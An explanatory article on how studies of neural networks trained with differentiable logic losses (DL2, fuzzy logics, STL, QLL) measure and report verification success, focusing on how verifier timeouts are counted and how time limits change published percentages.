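# How verification success is measured and reported for neural networks trained with logic losses

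## What does it mean to verify a network trained with a logic loss?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated region. The proof covers even inputs that appear in no dataset, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found that a change too small for a person to see can change the label that even a very accurate image classifier gives a picture.

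Most neural networks fail verification because they never learn the required property from their training data. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) calls this the biggest obstacle to verification. Logic losses are one way to address it. A differentiable logic translates the written requirement into a numerical function with gradients, and training penalises the network according to that function alongside its usual loss. After training, a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the requirement, usually once for each of several hundred test images, and studies report the percentage of these attempts that succeed.

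Two studies from overlapping teams show where such a percentage comes from. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025) is a poster from Maynooth University in Ireland. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) tests a new differentiable logic called Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL.

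### From a written property to a training loss

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. A classifier f takes the 784 pixel values of a picture and returns ten scores, one per digit. Suppose the picture x̂ shows a 7, so that the true class y is 7. A property for this one picture might read:

for every x with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x)_y ≥ δ

The norm ‖x − x̂‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The score for 7 must stay at or above the threshold δ for every combination of pixel changes in which no pixel changes by more than ε. The allowed images therefore form a 784-dimensional cube centred on the original picture.

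Researchers call this property strong classification robustness. It began as a substitute for the more natural requirement that 7 remain the top-scoring digit, because picking the top score is not a differentiable operation. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that DL2, an early differentiable logic, put a threshold on the true class instead. If the ten scores are probabilities that add up to 1, any threshold above 0.5 guarantees that the true class scores highest (DL2 used 0.52). A threshold on raw scores, known as logits, does not guarantee this. Flinkow and colleagues apply δ to logits in the QLL paper, and they note that the label can then change while the property still holds.

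Properties can also cover input regions other than cubes around images. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) write properties in the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P picks out the inputs and Q states what the outputs must satisfy. For ACAS Xu, an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance network, P sets ranges for distance, angle and speed without referring to any data point.

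Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower a prediction loss L, typically cross-entropy, which shrinks as the network gives more probability to the correct digit. Training with a logic loss adds a second term. On the Maynooth poster, Flinkow and colleagues minimise the average, over the training data, of

λ · L(x̂, y) + (1 − λ) · L_φ(x̂, x\*, y)

Here L_φ is the penalty that the differentiable logic produces from the property φ, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and x\* is the worst input in the region that an attack can find. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it computes how the penalty changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the penalty, and pulls any pixel that has left the cube back in. Training then changes the network's weights to lower the combined loss, with the penalty evaluated at the input where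 the attack stopped.

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023), an earlier comparison of several logics, found that the weight λ was difficult to tune and significantly influenced how well the logics worked. In the QLL experiments, Flinkow and colleagues compute the weight instead of choosing it by hand. They leave the prediction loss unweighted and multiply the penalty by 0.5 · ‖∇L‖ / ‖∇L_φ‖, so the penalty's gradient is always half the size of the prediction loss's gradient. They use the same factor of 0.5 for every logic rather than tuning it for each one. This is fair in one sense, though a common setting can still suit one logic better than another.

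Four families of differentiable logic recur in this literature, and Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, set the first three side by side:

- DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics, turns "a ≤ b" into the penalty max(a − b, 0), adds penalties for "and" and multiplies them for "or", so that 0 means true and a positive value measures the violation.
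- Fuzzy logics give every statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1 and combine the degrees by a fixed rule, such as the minimum (Gödel logic) or the product.
- STL, a version of Signal Temporal Logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted to gradient-based learning, uses the whole number line, lets the sign separate true from false, and interprets "and" by an exponentially weighted formula.
- QLL also uses the whole number line, but builds "and" and "or" from log-sum-exp, a smooth stand-in for the maximum and minimum that comes closer to them as a parameter p grows.

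DL2 differs from STL and QLL once the score exceeds δ. Let δ be 0.7 and the score for 7 at the worst input be 0.5, which gives a DL2 penalty of 0.2. If training raises that score to 0.9, the DL2 penalty and its gradient both become 0, so the logic loss no longer affects training at that input. STL and QLL in effect use the plain difference, which is now −0.2 and would keep falling if the score rose further, so they continue to reward a safety margin. DL2's zero gradient also hampers the attack, because PGD has no gradient to follow from a point where the penalty is 0 in every direction.

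The property of the 7 is a single comparison, so it doesn't use the rules for "and". Those rules matter for a property with several parts, such as "7 outscores each of the other nine digits". If a network fails two of those comparisons, by 0.3 and by 0.1, DL2 adds the misses and gives a penalty of 0.4. A plain maximum gives 0.3 and ignores the smaller miss. QLL with p = 5 gives about 0.36, mostly from the larger miss.

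### Why a low loss is not a proof

A trained network may have a logic loss of zero on every training picture and still violate the property. One reason is that the PGD attack used in training checks only a few dozen points in each region. Even if pixels could take only the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, a cube with ε = 0.1 would contain more than 10^1,100 different pictures. The loss is defined by the worst point in the region, but training uses the worst point that PGD found. Another reason is that PGD searches near training pictures, whereas the verifier checks regions around test pictures.

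Translating logic into numbers can create a second gap. If two statements are each false by a margin of 0.1, joining them with "or" gives a false statement. But QLL's smooth "or" with p = 5 gives about −0.04, which is on the satisfied side of zero, because the soft minimum is slightly below the true minimum. Flinkow and colleagues prove that the sign of the value matches the truth of the formula only in the limit of infinite p, where the smooth operations become the exact maximum and minimum. They list as a limitation that they have no rigorous bound relating the loss to satisfaction of the exact property. Such a bound would be useful because evaluating a loss takes far less computation than running a verifier.

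### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network with fixed weights and checks whether it meets a given property on a given region. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this task as a search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q. For the 7, that is a picture within ε of the original whose score for 7 falls below δ. The verifier either finds a counterexample or concludes that none exists.

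The two answers often appear as "SAT" and "UNSAT", terms from logic that are easy to read the wrong way round because UNSAT is the good outcome. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) explains that "SAT", for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists, and "UNSAT" means that there is none.

Verification often ends without determining whether the property holds, and such an outcome is not evidence either way. The search may reach its time limit or run out of memory, the method may be too coarse to settle the question, or the software may not support some operation in the network. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports several such outcomes for one robustness property. The verifier ERAN returned an inconclusive result, Reluplex and BaB could not attempt the problem because of unsupported operations, and nnenum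 stopped with a generic error.

Each query therefore ends in one of three ways. It is verified if the verifier proved the property, falsified if the verifier found a counterexample, and undecided otherwise. Write V, F and U for the three counts and N for their sum:

N = V + F + U

If a verifier receives ten queries, proves six, refutes one and times out on three, then N = 10, V = 6, F = 1 and U = 3.

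A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property, so V contains no mistakes. A complete verifier would settle every query given unlimited time and memory, but under a 30-second limit it can leave as many queries open as any other verifier.

A proof also applies only to the query that was verified, so a proof about one picture of a 7 guarantees nothing about the next picture. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check a copy of the network translated into a common file format, ONNX, and that they may use exact real numbers where the original program uses rounded ones. Researchers have found discrepancies between the two representations.

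### Three measures of success

The same trained network can have very different percentages depending on how one looks for violations. Casadio and colleagues distinguished three measures, and later work on logic losses has largely adopted their names. In the formulas below, X is a finite set of data points, |X| is its size, B(x̂, ε) is the region around x̂, and P(x) is the requirement on the network's output at x. The bracket [ … ] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

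**Constraint accuracy** relies on random samples. Draw a set S(x̂, n) of n points uniformly from the region around each x̂ and record the fraction that meet the requirement:

CAcc(X) = (1/|X|) Σ_{x̂ ∈ X} (1/n) Σ_{x ∈ S(x̂, n)} [P(x)]

Constraint accuracy estimates how rarely a random input would violate the property. It is a weak test because random points tend to miss the counterexamples in a space of 784 dimensions. Casadio and colleagues measured constraint accuracies of 100% for one robustness property and over 98% for another, judged these figures deceptively high, and left the measure out of their detailed discussion.

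**Constraint security** relies on an attack. Let A(x̂) be the input that the attack returns:

CSec(X) = (1/|X|) Σ_{x̂ ∈ X} [P(A(x̂))]

Each data point contributes 0 or 1, based on whether the attack found a violation. The result depends on the attack as well as the network, because a weak attack can make an insecure network look secure.

**Constraint satisfaction** relies on proof:

CSat(X) = (1/|X|) Σ_{x̂ ∈ X} [P(x) for all x ∈ B(x̂, ε)]

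Suppose 97 of 100 random points near the 7 meet the requirement, but PGD finds a point that does not. The picture adds 0.97 to the sum for constraint accuracy and 0 to each of the other two. On the same set of pictures, constraint satisfaction cannot exceed constraint security, because an attack cannot find a violation where there is none. Constraint accuracy can be higher or lower than constraint security. Casadio and colleagues recommend using the attack for tuning, because it is faster and shows finer trends, and the verifier for confirmation.

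Papers do not name these measures consistently, which can mislead readers who compare results. The DL2 paper uses "constraint accuracy" for the attack-based measure that Casadio and colleagues call constraint security. The set X also varies. Casadio and colleagues refer to the training set in their definitions, although their own verification results come from 200 test images, and Flinkow and colleagues restate the definitions for the test set.

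The bracket in the formula for constraint satisfaction is 1 if the property holds throughout the region and 0 if it fails anywhere in it. A verifier may time out before establishing which value is correct, as happened with three of the ten queries above. Each of those queries has a correct value, but nobody knows it. The definition doesn't specify whether to count an undecided query as 0, drop it from the set or list it separately, so anyone reporting a percentage needs a further rule.

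### The designs of the two studies

One panel of the Maynooth poster covers verification. The others cover the derivatives of the logics' connectives, how far logical truths remain true under fuzzy logics, and training runs without a verifier. For the verification panel, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on the data alone as a baseline, with DL2, and with a fuzzy logic not named on the panel. The property is strong classification robustness, as for the 7 above, and they trained with ε = 0.4. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a very large region, in which a black pixel can become mid-grey.

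They then drew 500 MNIST images at random and ran Marabou, a verifier based on linear programming and logical constraint solving, for at most 30 seconds per image. They did this at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gave nine verification results. The poster reports each result as both a percentage and a fraction, alongside prediction accuracy and constraint security. It does not give the value of δ or the network's architecture, and it does not mention repeated training runs with different seeds. It refers readers to a longer journal article of the same title, which Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) first released as a preprint.

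In the broader QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues compare QLL with a baseline, DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager), though they test the fuzzy logics on only three of the seven combinations of property and dataset. Besides MNIST, they use Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format and size but shows clothes, shoes and bags, and their own set of 340 colour photographs of dice. They use 272 of these photographs for training and 68 for testing. Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network has to identify all three.

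| Property | What must hold throughout the region | Data | ε in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | The true class's logit is at least δ | MNIST (δ = 0.7), Fashion-MNIST (δ = 0.6) | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Classification robustness | The true class has the largest logit | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 |
| Clothing/Footwear | A garment's logit is at least that of every shoe class, and the reverse | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 |
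| Not-Both | The network never predicts two opposite faces together | Dice | 4/255 |
| Exactly-One | The network predicts exactly one face of each opposite pair | Dice | 4/255 |

For strong classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST, the paper's list of settings gives ε = 0.2, but its full table of results labels the same experiment ε = 0.1. As written, the Clothing/Footwear property holds for every picture of trousers or bags, whatever the network does, because trousers and bags belong to neither group.

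The networks are deliberately small because the computation needed for verification rises steeply with size. Each has two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. Even so, verification took about 8 days and 19 hours of computing time, compared with 3 days and 17 hours for training. The paper runs each configuration with five seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation over the five networks.

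To measure constraint security, Flinkow and colleagues attack each network twice, once using the gradients of the logic that trained it and once always using QLL's. The second attack guards against a logic that appears to perform well only because its own gradients produce weak attacks. To measure constraint satisfaction, they use the verifier Marabou through Vehicle, a specification language that compiles properties into verifier queries. They check a fixed random subset of the test images, of unstated size, at the training ε and at half of it. The time limit is again 30 seconds, but it applies to each "verification instance", whereas the poster's applies "per image". The results table lists the verified percentage and, in a column headed "unknown", the instances that Marabou could neither prove nor disprove in time.

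## How should queries that the verifier leaves undecided be counted?

Suppose again that a verifier receives ten queries, proves six, refutes one and times out on three. A study could report a success rate of 60% if it counts the timeouts as failures, 86% if it excludes them, or a range from 60% to 90% if it allows for either outcome. Studies of logic losses have treated timeouts in more than one way, and the Maynooth group changed its method between 2025 and 2026.

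### Four ways to count

| Treatment of undecided queries | Formula | Ten-query example | Assumption, if the figure stands for how often the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (verified share) | V/N | 60% | No undecided query holds |
| Leave them out (decided-only share) | V/(V+F) | 85.7% | Undecided queries hold as often as decided ones |
| List them separately | V/N and U/N | 60% verified, 30% undecided | None |
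| Report an interval | V/N to (V+U)/N | 60–90% | None |

The verified share is the exact fraction of queries that the verifier proved. An engineer who may rely only on proved properties needs no other number. However, the verified share can underestimate the share of regions in which the property actually holds, because it counts every timeout as a violation. Two equally robust networks can have different verified shares just because one of them is harder to analyse.

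The decided-only share is never lower than the verified share, and it can be far higher. If a verifier proves one query and times out on the other 499, the decided-only share is 100%, while the verified share is 0.2%. Decided-only shares for two networks can also cover different sets of images, even if both networks are tested on the same 500, because the verifier may time out on different images for each network.

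Reporting undecided queries separately lets readers decide how to count them. Given the verified share V/N and the undecided share U/N, readers can calculate the falsified share, which is the remainder, and the other figures. However, two numbers per network do not always produce a ranking.

The interval combines the same two numbers. Its lower end is the share that would hold if every undecided query failed, and its upper end is the share if every one held. The true share for the tested images lies between them, provided the verifier is sound and the counterexamples are genuine. The decided-only share, V/(V+F), also always falls inside the interval, since adding U to both its top and bottom cannot lower it. The interval's width is U/N, the share of queries left undecided. It does not include sampling error, which comes from testing only some of the available images.

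Bounding a result from both sides is an older practice in neural network verification. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) bounds adversarial error, the share of test images for which some allowed change makes the classifier wrong. In the notation used here, the lower bound is F/N, which rises with each adversarial example found, and the upper bound is 1 − V/N, which falls with each certificate of robustness. Subtracting both bounds from 1 gives the interval in the table. For two of the networks, the method produced either a certificate or an adversarial example for every test image at every ε tried, so U was 0 and the interval shrank to a single value.

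### The Maynooth MNIST results, recounted

On the Maynooth poster, Flinkow and colleagues report that, at ε = 0.4, 20.51% of queries (73/356) were verified for DL2 and 9.22% (27/293) for fuzzy logic. They drew 500 images, so 144 are missing from the DL2 total and 207 from the fuzzy logic total. They mention the 30-second time limit but don't explain what happened to the missing images.

Flinkow and colleagues explain in a note under the corresponding table in the journal article that it gives "the verified fraction of queries that did not time out". The percentages are therefore shares of the decided queries only. *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, another poster, by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, gives the same MNIST figures without mentioning a time limit. A reader of that poster alone could notice that images are missing but could not tell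 why.

The fractions give all three counts if Marabou ended every query that did not time out with a proof or a counterexample. F is then the denominator minus V, and U is 500 minus the denominator. The journal article adds results for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.35 and gives the threshold δ as 3.0.

| ε | Network | V | F | U | Decided-only share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Baseline | 195 | 196 | 109 | 49.9% | 39.0–60.8% |
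| 0.1 | DL2 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 99.8% | 99.0–99.8% |
| 0.1 | Fuzzy logic | 498 | 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 99.6–99.8% |
| 0.2 | Baseline | 3 | 441 | 56 | 0.7% | 0.6–11.8% |
| 0.2 | DL2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 93.0% | 76.8–94.2% |
| 0.2 | Fuzzy logic | 368 | 29 | 103 | 92.7% | 73.6–94.2% |
| 0.3 | DL2 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 55.3% | 36.6–70.4% |
| 0.3 | Fuzzy logic | 157 | 144 | 199 | 52.2% | 31.4–71.2% |
| 0.35 | DL2 | 117 | 228 | 155 | 33.9% | 23.4–54.4% |
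| 0.35 | Fuzzy logic | 84 | 225 | 191 | 27.2% | 16.8–55.0% |
| 0.4 | DL2 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 20.5% | 14.6–43.4% |
| 0.4 | Fuzzy logic | 27 | 266 | 207 | 9.2% | 5.4–46.8% |
| 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 | Baseline | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The lower end of each interval is the verified share. At ε = 0.4 this share is 14.6% for DL2 and 5.4% for fuzzy logic, and leaving out the timeouts multiplies DL2's figure by 1.4 and fuzzy logic's by 1.7. DL2's lead therefore grows from 9.2 to 11.3 percentage points, but the ratio of its share to fuzzy logic's falls from 2.7 to 2.2.

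Which logic did better depends on whether one counts proofs or counterexamples. DL2 has more proofs at every ε from 0.2 upwards. Both logics have 29 counterexamples at ε = 0.2, but fuzzy logic has fewer at the three larger values (144 against 148, 225 against 228, and 266 against 283). The first two differences are only a few images. At ε = 0.4, the fuzzy-logic network could still satisfy the property on more images than the DL2 network, because 207 of its queries are undecided. At ε = 0.1, fuzzy logic has three more proofs than DL2, a difference that does not appear in the decided-only shares.

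One can work out what it would take for fuzzy logic to overtake DL2 at ε = 0.4. If the same fraction q of undecided queries holds for both networks, the two totals are equal when

73 + 144q = 27 + 207q

which gives q ≈ 0.73. Fuzzy logic would lead only if nearly three quarters of all the undecided queries held. But the fraction need not be the same for both. If none of DL2's undecided queries held, 47 of fuzzy logic's 207 would be enough.

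The improvement over the baseline is much clearer than any difference between the logics. At ε = 0.2, the baseline satisfies the property on at most 11.8% of the images and the DL2 network on at least 76.8%, a gain of at least 65 percentage points however undecided queries are counted. At ε = 0.1, the gain is at least 38 points for either logic. From ε = 0.3 upwards, Marabou refuted the property on all 500 images for the baseline, so every proof for another network is an improvement. In the journal article, Flinkow and colleagues conclude that training with logical constraints improves verified satisfaction regardless of the logic. They do not rank DL2 against fuzzy logic when discussing the verification results, and the counts would not support a firm ranking.

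### Do undecided queries hold as often as decided ones?

Let d be the decided-only share and let q again be the fraction of undecided queries for which the property holds. The true share among the N tested queries is then

(V + qU)/N = d + (q − d) · U/N

The second form, which follows from V = d(N − U), shows that the decided-only share is correct only when q = d or no query is undecided. Leaving out the undecided queries understates how often the property holds if q exceeds d and overstates it if q is below d, with an error that grows in proportion to U/N.

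If q = d, about 19 of the fuzzy-logic network's 207 undecided queries would hold at ε = 0.4, and about 95 of 103 would hold at ε = 0.2. The assumption therefore requires most timeouts to be violations at ε = 0.4 but non-violations at ε = 0.2.

Queries that time out probably include many true properties, because a verifier needs only one bad input to refute a property but must cover the whole region to prove it. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a neural network that detects wildfires, gives running times for 2,011 monotonicity queries, all of which finished within five minutes. The average was about 226 seconds, and proofs took about 25 seconds longer than counterexamples. A shorter time limit would probably have cut off more proofs than counterexamples, although the gap is only about a tenth of the average running time.

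More direct evidence comes from *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which adds a step to Marabou that probes ahead during its search. On a set of MNIST queries, the modified verifier proved 35 more than the original. An appreciable number of the queries that one version of a verifier leaves undecided can therefore be true. The result does not give a value of q for networks trained with a logic loss, which may have a different mix of hard queries.

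There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A property that holds by a wide margin is usually easier to prove than one that barely holds, so the queries still undecided after 30 seconds are likely to include many borderline cases. Where nearly all decided queries hold, as at ε = 0.2 for both logics, these borderline cases probably hold less often than the rest. Training can also make counterexamples harder to find, because the violations that remain are the ones PGD tended to miss.

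So the bias probably changes direction with the difficulty of the property. The decided-only shares of about 93% at ε = 0.2 are likely to be somewhat too high. At ε = 0.4, a decided-only share of 9.2% could easily be too low, because it is correct only if more than nine in ten of the queries that timed out have violations. These guesses give only the direction of the bias, and the published counts do not determine q.

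When most queries are undecided, the success rate depends heavily on how they are counted. *veriFIRE* also tests whether blurring an image can change the network's output in a forbidden way. For 2,011 such queries, it lists 548 proofs and 212 counterexamples, which leaves 1,251 undecided. The verified share is 27% of all queries, but would be 72% if only decided queries were counted. The share of queries for which the property holds is between 27%, if it holds for none of the undecided queries, and 89%, if it holds for all of them.

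### How an attack narrows the interval

A verifier is not the only source of counterexamples. If PGD finds an allowed input on which the network violates the property, anyone can run the network on that input and confirm the violation. The query then moves from undecided to falsified, even if the verifier timed out on it. Let F\* be the number of queries that the verifier or the attack refuted. The interval becomes

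V/N to (N − F\*)/N

The lower end does not change, because a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. Using this formula exactly requires attacking the same images that the verifier checked and recording the outcome for each image, since the attack and the verifier may refute different images.

The QLL experiments show how much an attack can narrow the interval. For classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, Flinkow and colleagues report that Marabou proved 10.4% of the queries for DL2-trained networks and left 26.4% undecided, so the share of true queries is between 10.4% and 36.8%. A PGD attack with QLL's gradients failed on only 23.1% of the test images, which lowers the upper end to about 23% and means that at least about half of the undecided queries must be false. For the QLL-trained networks, the same attack narrows the interval from 46.0–76.0% to about 46–68%. These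 figures are approximate because they are means over five networks and because the attack covered the whole test set, while Marabou checked a subset.

Here gradient steps found many violations that Marabou had not found within its time limit. This weakens the idea that verifiers find counterexamples quickly and that most properties on which they time out are therefore true.

An attack that uses the wrong gradients does not lower the upper end. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same DL2 networks with DL2's own gradients, the attack failed on 70.4% of the images, far above the upper end of 36.8% that Marabou's results already give. The difference is larger for strong classification robustness at ε = 0.1, where an attack with DL2's gradients found no violations, so constraint security was 100%. An attack with QLL's gradients reduced it to 62.7%, and Marabou refuted enough queries to lower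 the upper end to 53.4%.

Constraint security was also 100% for both DL2 and fuzzy logic on the MNIST networks in the Maynooth study. The attack therefore does not change either interval at ε = 0.4, even though Marabou found 283 counterexamples for one network and 266 for the other.

In the journal article, Flinkow and colleagues describe a notable gap between constraint security and verified satisfaction. Part of that gap comes from undecided queries, so its size depends on how those queries are counted. For DL2 at ε = 0.4, the verified share is 14.6%, which is 85.4 percentage points below 100%. Counterexamples that the attack missed account for 56.6 of these points. Timeouts account for the other 28.8, and these may or may not be failures of the attack.

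The same split helps to check a central claim of the QLL paper, that training with QLL leaves a smaller gap than training with other logics. On strong classification robustness for MNIST, constraint security under each logic's own attack is 100% for both DL2 and QLL. The gap for DL2 is 75.8 points, with 46.6 from counterexamples and 29.2 from undecided queries. The gap for QLL is 6.6 points, all from undecided queries. QLL would have the smaller gap even if every undecided query were true for DL2 and false for QLL. However, STL has exactly the same figures as QLL on this property, so the result does not show that QLL leaves a smaller gap than STL.

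### From dropped timeouts to separate counts

The dice experiments show how the group's reporting changed. *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, a 2025 poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, tested whether networks avoid predicting two opposite faces of a die at once, on 69 test images with ε = 16/255. It compared existing logics and a smooth logic the team was still developing, whose connectives are similar to those of QLL.

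| Network | Result on the poster | Missing images | Interval if the missing images are undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% (0/66) | 3 | 0–4.3% |
| DL2 | 0% (0/49) | 20 | 0–29.0% |
| Gödel | 0% (0/65) | 4 | 0–5.8% |
| Reichenbach | 0% (0/65) | 4 | 0–5.8% |
| The team's smooth logic | 100% (66/66) | 3 | 95.7–100% |

The poster does not mention timeouts, but its denominators follow the same pattern as those in the MNIST table, where the journal article confirms that the missing images timed out. If timeouts also explain the poster's denominators, the new logic's verified share is 95.7%, and 100% is possible but unproven. The new logic leads the other four networks however timeouts are counted.

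DL2's 0% is less conclusive than the baseline's. The verifier proved the property for none of the 69 images, so DL2's verified and decided-only shares are both 0%, but it left 20 images undecided. The DL2 network might therefore satisfy the property on up to 20 images, more than a quarter of the total, while the baseline, also reported as 0%, could satisfy it on at most three.

By March 2026 the group marked timeouts openly. In the workshop slides *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, Flinkow and Monahan (2026) report dice results at three values of ε and show the number of timed-out inputs as a superscript. At ε = 16/255, their new logic scores 91.2 with 5 timeouts, and DL2 scores 1.5 with 1 timeout.

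The denominator also changed. The dice test set in the later QLL paper has 68 images, and 62 out of 68 is 91.2%. If the slides had excluded the five timeouts, the denominator would be 63, and no whole number of proofs out of 63 rounds to 91.2%. The new figure is therefore a verified share, which implies 62 proofs, five timeouts and one counterexample, with an interval of 91.2–98.5%.

The new logic's verification success is 100% on the poster but 91.2% in the slides at the same ε. Much of this difference comes from the counting rules. The slides' result would be 98.4% under the poster's rule, and the poster's result would be 95.7% under the slides' rule. The rest comes from using different networks, which also differ in prediction accuracy (91.3% on the poster and 78.9% in the slides).

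The QLL paper of May 2026 goes further by reporting undecided queries in a separate "unknown" column. The strong classification robustness results show that both this column and the verified column are percentages of all queries. For QLL on MNIST, 93.4% of queries are verified and 6.6% are unknown, which adds up to 100%. Under the older convention, the same result would have appeared as 100% verified.

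Switching conventions can reverse a ranking even within this one paper. On the Clothing/Footwear property at ε = 0.1, Flinkow and colleagues verify 90.4% of queries and leave 8.2% undecided for QLL with p = 2. With p = 5, they verify 87.2% and leave 12.0% undecided. Excluding undecided queries changes the verified shares, computed from these means, to 98.5% for p = 2 and 99.1% for p = 5, so p = 5 ranks higher despite having fewer proofs. Under both conventions, the difference between the settings is small compared with the variation across seeds.

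In their introduction, Flinkow and colleagues quote only the verified share, for example 46.0% for QLL on MNIST classification robustness against at most 10.4% for DL2. These figures are lower bounds, and showing that QLL is better requires comparing its lower bound with DL2's upper bound, which counts undecided queries as verified. DL2's upper bound is 36.8%, so QLL's average stays ahead however undecided queries are counted. On the Exactly-One property for dice, QLL's lead over STL can disappear, because QLL has 14.7% verified, while STL has 10.6% verified and 4.4% undecided, giving an upper bound of 15.0%.

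Averaging over seeds gives another reason to keep undecided queries in the denominator. The network from each seed is tested on the same N queries, so the mean of V/N over five networks equals total proofs divided by total queries. Decided-only shares lack this property. For example, if one network has 90 proofs and 10 counterexamples out of 100 queries, and another has one proof and 99 timeouts, their decided-only shares are 90% and 100%. These average 95%, although the verifier proved only 91 of the 200 queries.

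## How does the verifier's time limit affect the result?

The counts V, F and U depend on the verifier's time limit, because a query that is undecided after 30 seconds might have an answer after 31. A study that raised its limit from 30 seconds to ten minutes could report a different verified share for the same network.

Of N queries, V(T) are verified, F(T) are falsified and U(T) are left undecided under a time limit T. As T grows, undecided queries become verified or falsified and stay that way, so the verified share V(T)/N can only rise. A published verified share is the value of V(T)/N at a single time limit. With a complete verifier and unlimited time and memory, U(T) would fall to 0, and V(T)/N would equal the share of regions in which the property holds.

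A short time limit can leave most queries undecided. The monotonicity queries in the veriFIRE study took about 226 seconds on average and never more than 300. At most 27% of them can have finished within 30 seconds, because a larger share would have brought the average below 226 even if every other query took the full 300. A 30-second limit would therefore have left at least 73% undecided.

### Why solving time varies so much

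The networks in the QLL experiments, like most networks that researchers verify, are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs z; otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. In either state the unit is a linear function, which a verifier can handle easily.

Suppose a verifier calculates that z lies between 0.2 and 1.5 for every picture in the region. The unit is then on throughout the region, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If the calculated range is instead −0.4 to 0.9, the unit is called unstable because it may be on for some pictures and off for others.

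A complete verifier deals with an unstable unit by splitting the query into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Two unstable units can give four cases, and s of them can give 2^s. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) expresses the worst-case running time of a complete verifier as

Ω(2^s) · O(KM)

Here 2^s is the number of cases and KM is the work per case (K passes through the network, each requiring M work). If each case took a millisecond, 15 unstable units could take 33 seconds, 20 could take 17 minutes and 40 could take 35 years. In this worst case, multiplying the time limit by ten lets the verifier handle only about three more unstable units.

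Verifiers seldom have to check every case. They first compute rough bounds on the network's output, and they don't split a case further if these bounds already prove the property for it. Solving time therefore also depends on the margin by which the property holds, since rough bounds are enough when the margin is wide. Flinkow and colleagues kept the number of ReLU units low in the QLL experiments by applying ReLU only after the first convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer.

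Training can change both the number of unstable units and the margin. If a network becomes less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, z varies less within the region and fewer units switch between on and off. If the loss rewards a wide margin, the verifier can settle more queries with rough bounds.

Certified training explicitly trains networks to be easier to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare methods based on interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. The training loss falls when these bounds prove the property. The resulting networks are easier to verify but generally much less accurate on ordinary images.

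The logic losses in the Maynooth and QLL studies use a single input found by an attack, so they don't directly reward a network for being easy to verify. They can still affect solving time, and the effect can differ between logics.

Two networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of unstable units. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, includes a set of queries that use such networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a program called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network to make some stable units unstable without changing the function it computes. The rewritten network has the same properties as the original, but they are harder to verify. The creators of these queries allow verifiers three times as long on the rewritten networks as on the originals.

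### How quicker proofs can inflate an improvement

A verified share can rise because the property holds in more regions or because the verifier proves it faster. Let H be the number of queries for which the property holds, and let g(T) be the fraction of those that the verifier proves within T. Then V(T) = H · g(T), and the difference between networks A and B is

V_B(T) − V_A(T) = (H_B − H_A) · g_A(T) + H_B · (g_B(T) − g_A(T))

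The first term is the part of the gain that comes from fewer violations. The second is the part that comes from quicker proofs.

Consider two invented networks, each tested on 100 queries:

| Network | Verified at T | Undecided at T | Falsified at T | Verified with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

B's verified share at T is 30 percentage points higher than A's. The property holds equally often for both networks, so the first term is 0. The verifier proves half of A's true properties in time and seven eighths of B's, so the second term is 80 × (0.875 − 0.5) = 30. A paper would be wrong to call B more robust on this evidence, although B is still the better choice for an engineer who has to finish verification within T.

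In practice nobody knows H or g(T), because the undecided queries have no answers. The published counts do limit what a longer run could show. At any longer time limit, B's lead over A must lie between

V_B − V_A − U_A  and  V_B + U_B − V_A

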